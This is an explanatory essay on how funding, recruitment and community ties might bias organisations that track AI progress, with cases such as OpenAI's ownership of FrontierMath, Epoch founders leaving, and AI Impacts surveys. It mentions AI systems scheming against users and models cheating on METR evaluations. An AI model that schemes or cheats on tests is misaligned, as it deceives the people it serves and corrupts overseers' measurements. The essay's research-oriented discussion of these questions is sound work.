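Open Philanthropy gave FRI an early grant of about $6.3 million over three years, and later funded its project with sceptics and concerned forecasters. Open Philanthropy also gave Metaculus about $5.5 million in 2022 and more in 2024. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from Tallinn. The AI Futures Project relies on charitable donations and has also received support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

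One funder has therefore supported at least four of the six trackers. If the funder's preferences affected their results, agreement among those four would be weaker evidence than it appears.

Sevilla says Epoch has had complete editorial control under this funding. In early 2025 he wrote that, as far as he could tell, Open Philanthropy mainly wanted evidence its staff could use in their models of AI. Two senior people there had especially praised Epoch's paper on how quickly algorithms improve, because it fed directly into those models. He felt free to reject topics that its staff suggested, and had done so.

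This is fairly reassuring about Epoch's results, but less so about its choice of subjects. A funder that suggests topics can affect what the public learns without changing any results, even if the organisation it funds turns some of the suggestions down. Epoch knows a lot about algorithmic progress partly because someone was willing to fund research on it.

Medical researchers can detect the influence of funding by comparing large numbers of trials. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by drug and device makers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Nobody can do the same for research on AI trends yet, because there are too few comparable studies with different funders.

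### What OpenAI bought with FrontierMath

The best-documented funding problem at an organisation that tracks AI came from a client, not from a donor worried about existential risk. Epoch approached several possible funders for a very hard mathematics test. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned the problems and could see the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing.

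Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. Epoch asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI said that day that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) noted that earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper, but didn't explain who owned the FrontierMath problems or who could see them.

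More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the test. Epoch had told them to keep the problems secret and not even to discuss them by email, so many assumed that no AI company would see the problems. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not which one. Epoch later admitted that it had told only those who asked.

A contractor made the arrangement public in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about it. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch had a separate set of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, later said this set was still being developed. He said he believed OpenAI's score was genuine, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running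 its own test.

Even if OpenAI kept a promise not to train on the FrontierMath problems, its researchers could have gained an advantage by testing many small models on them and keeping whichever changes raised the score. OpenAI staff said they had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development, and nobody has produced evidence that they did.

The 50 held-out problems can reveal serious cheating but not a modest advantage. Suppose a model's true score is 25%. The range of chance variation in the difference between its scores on the 50 held-out problems and the other 250 is about

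1.96 × √[0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)] ≈ 0.13

so the two scores would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before the gap was clearly more than luck.

Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and reported a score of about 10%, much lower than in the December demonstration. The difference doesn't show that OpenAI lied, because the released model wasn't the one demonstrated, OpenAI may have given the earlier model more computing power, and Epoch used a larger set of problems. But Epoch published the lower score even though OpenAI had paid for the test, which is good evidence that OpenAI didn't control Epoch's results.

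OpenAI's contract did distort public understanding. For the first month, readers judged a very high score without knowing that the company reporting it owned the test. OpenAI probably paid Epoch far less than Coefficient Giving has; one outsider roughly estimated the benchmark's cost at $400,000 to $2 million. But OpenAI's payment did more visible damage to Epoch's credibility, so the terms of a payment can matter more than its size.

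Epoch has since promised to tell all contributors about industry funding before they take part, and to name the funders when it releases a benchmark. It also intends to own its future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them. It worked with OpenAI again in 2026, on an audit of FrontierMath's data and on software to check answers to open problems. It lists both projects publicly.

### Two founders who left in opposite directions

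Besiroglu left Epoch in the spring of 2025 with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data. Its stated aim is to enable the full automation of the economy. The other two founders, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, also came from Epoch.

Some effective altruists were furious, and one publicly called Barnett a "sellout and traitor". They thought Epoch's staff had accepted money from people worried about AI and used it to learn where AI was going, and were now using that knowledge to speed up AI development. A more careful critic compared the founders to a lawyer who builds a reputation at an environmental charity and then joins a timber company. Many governments make officials wait before taking certain private jobs, partly because an obvious conflict of interest damages trust even if the official has done nothing wrong.

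Barnett replied that Mechanize had separate funding and didn't plan to make meaningful use of tools or data from his previous work. As far as he knew, no grant that had paid him came with a condition about slowing AI down. He also rejected the idea that employees owe lasting loyalty to the views of their employer's past funders.

Others pointed out that Epoch had never been a safety organisation. They were right about what Epoch promised, since *Announcing Epoch* described work to support AI strategy and improve forecasts, and didn't commit the group to slowing AI or making it safe. But the misunderstanding was reasonable, because Epoch raised money and recruited on the EA Forum. Its main funder also placed one of its early grants to Epoch under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", according to Open Philanthropy's *Epoch AI Worldview Investigations*.

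Marius Hobbhahn, another of Epoch's seven founders, had already left to start Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems scheme against the people who use them. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu helped to build the same organisation and then drew nearly opposite conclusions about what to do. This suggests that Epoch did not select staff for their fear of AI or their enthusiasm for it.

But both men seem to think AI will change the world enormously. Few people would join a group that tracks AI chips if they expected AI to be a passing fad. Epoch may therefore have recruited people with a good range of views on how dangerous AI is but a narrower range on how important it is. If so, staff on either side of the safety debate would be slower to notice evidence that progress is stalling.

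Some commenters concluded that safety funders should insist on hiring people who share their values. That might prevent another case like Mechanize, but it would remove the disagreement that makes Epoch's figures easier to trust. Another critic blamed Mechanize for making that loss more likely, because funders who feel exploited will be less willing to support organisations that employ sceptics.

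METR's recruitment raises a different concern. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* notes that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies, and that it has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The first group might be too sympathetic to the companies METR assesses, and the second too ready to see danger. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it was criticising a community that includes its backer.)

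### A community that produces its own knowledge

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how beliefs about AI risk spread. Sociologists use "epistemic culture" to mean the practices by which a group decides what it knows. Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruism, longtermism (the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority) and existential risk research have merged into a single community around AI safety.

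They examine four of its activities: online forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They describe these as reinforcing one another. Forums and careers advisers attract newcomers, forecasts make the work seem urgent, and research jobs and prizes reward people who work on the community's questions. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, and bring the community's ideas with them.

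Trackers fit this description well, since several grew out of the same forums and have the same funders. The study helps explain how a group could come to share an assumption without anyone imposing it, but it doesn't test whether particular forecasts or measurements are wrong. A close community can still be right, as with climate scientists, who also train one another, share funders and advise governments.

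In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI timelines and risk, and received 135. It gave FRI a separate $75,000 prize for its account of the 2022 tournament, in which the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI well below 1%. In this case, the funder rewarded work that challenged its own outlook, though the prize doesn't show that it changed its views.

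Beliefs probably affect some kinds of tracking more than others. Two people who disagree about AI can still agree on a count of chips, but they are much more likely to disagree about whether a transcript shows an agent scheming or just confused. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who fear that studies of AI scheming are repeating the mistakes of the 1970s, when scientists tried to teach apes language and read too much into the results.

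In that episode, Herbert Terrace caught the mistake himself. He had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could make sentences, but when he reviewed his video recordings, he saw that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers' signs. He published this in 1979. METR's investigators could guard against the same error by asking people with different expectations to classify a sample of transcripts without knowing which model produced each one.

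### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has tried to get away from the opinions of its own community by asking AI researchers in general. Its surveys go to people who have recently published at leading conferences, most of whom don't work on safety. The first three had these results:

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | Even chance of human-level AI |
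|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |

Human-level AI here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the fourth column, respondents assumed that such machines would exist and divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The survey gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

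In 2023, Katja Grace and her co-authors also asked some participants directly about the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Depending on the wording, the median answer was 5% or 10%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. People who quote the survey as a warning rarely mention that 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones.

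The low response rate is the obvious weakness, since researchers who worry about AI might be more willing to spend time on a survey about its future. How much this matters depends on how much more willing they are:

true share = s / [s + k × (1 − s)]

Here s is the share of respondents who are worried, and k is how many times as likely a worried researcher is to respond as an unworried one. If s is 38% and k is 2, the true share of worried researchers is about 23%. If worried researchers are half as likely to respond, the true share is about 55%.

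Grace and her co-authors tried to limit the problem by paying participants and telling people little about the questions before they agreed to take part. In 2016 they also used public information, such as seniority and citation counts, to compare respondents with a sample of non-respondents, and found the two groups fairly similar. These precautions are reasonable, but the comparison can't rule out the bias that critics care about, because a professor who fears extinction can have as many citations as one who dismisses the idea.

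Individual questions can have far fewer answers than the whole survey. After the 2022 survey, campaigners widely repeated that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction from a failure to control AI. This was a claim about the whole profession, but only 162 people had answered that question, about 4% of those AI Impacts had contacted.

Grace has argued for slowing AI down, so readers might suspect her of wording the questions to produce alarming answers. The survey's mention of extinction may have had some effect. But the median stayed at 5% while the sample grew about eightfold and came to include more conferences, so it doesn't just reflect who was in the first group. The surveys are decent evidence that concern about extinction extends well beyond the people Ahmed and colleagues describe, but poor evidence that the risk is 5%, because researchers have no more information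 than anyone else about how an unprecedented event will turn out.

### Money and policy

Critics also accuse funders of using the groups they support to shape policy. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was financing the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices and government agencies. Critics told Politico that this drew lawmakers' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms such as discrimination. That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI the same year it received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy.

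Horizon says it takes no policy positions and doesn't direct its fellows' work. RAND's policy is that funders have no influence over its findings or recommendations. Epoch says it neither lobbies nor recommends policies, and METR says independent funding helps keep its research accurate.

These replies deal with direct instructions, but most of the influence probably works in other ways. A funder that pays many people to think about catastrophic risk makes that risk more prominent in government, even if each of them is independent. The order's compute threshold is a plausible example, because donors worried about powerful AI had paid for figures on training compute, while people concerned about other harms had fewer figures to offer.

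Critics who think Open Philanthropy is biased disagree about the direction. Some think it is too soft on AI companies. They point out that Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of its grants, invested in Anthropic, and they say Open Philanthropy is reluctant to fund groups that would confront the companies.

### Do the errors run one way?

If belief or funding biased trackers towards alarm, they should mostly err by making AI look too fast or too dangerous, and should be slow to publish anything reassuring. The record is mixed:

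| Result | Published by | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced developers worked more slowly with AI in early 2025 | METR | Against alarm |
| An error had inflated recent models' time horizons | METR | The error favoured faster progress |
| Counting cheating as failure gave the lowest of three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Against alarm |
| AI moved at about 65% of the pace that *AI 2027* predicted for 2025 | AI Futures Project | The error favoured faster progress |
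| Tournament forecasters underestimated AI progress | FRI | The error favoured slower progress |
| The released o3 scored far below OpenAI's figure | Epoch | Against the sponsor |

METR's developer trial is probably the clearest case of a group publishing a result it had no reason to want. The trial made AI look less useful while METR was becoming famous for a graph of rapid progress. METR's *Why donate?* presents the trial to potential donors as one of the group's main achievements.

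FRI's underestimates are less useful for judging FRI than they look, because its staff didn't make the forecasts and most of the superforecasters who did were not part of the AI safety community. The two errors that trackers' own staff made, in METR's software and in *AI 2027*, were both in the direction critics would predict. The trackers reported both errors themselves, which is reassuring about their honesty but doesn't explain the errors' direction.

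Two errors can easily go the same way by chance. Even five unrelated errors would all run in one direction about 6% of the time, or 2 × (1/2)⁵, if each were equally likely to go either way. A slight bias is much harder to detect. If 60% of a tracker's errors favoured alarm instead of 50%, a critic would need about 200 independent errors to have a good chance of noticing.

Bias can also come from what is left out of published results. Counting errors in those results won't detect when Epoch decides not to write about a subject or a company removes evidence from a METR report. A group could get every published number right and still give a skewed picture by asking only questions whose answers tend to alarm people, or only questions whose answers interest investors.

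A good record on capabilities also doesn't show that an organisation judges the risk of catastrophe well. METR found an error in its software by recalculating its time horizons, but its staff have no similar calculation to check whether they are too worried about loss of control or not worried enough.

Outsiders can check much of the trackers' work when the data is released. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the time-horizon results by a different method and got almost the same trend, so METR's preferences are unlikely to have created it. They could not reanalyse METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence.
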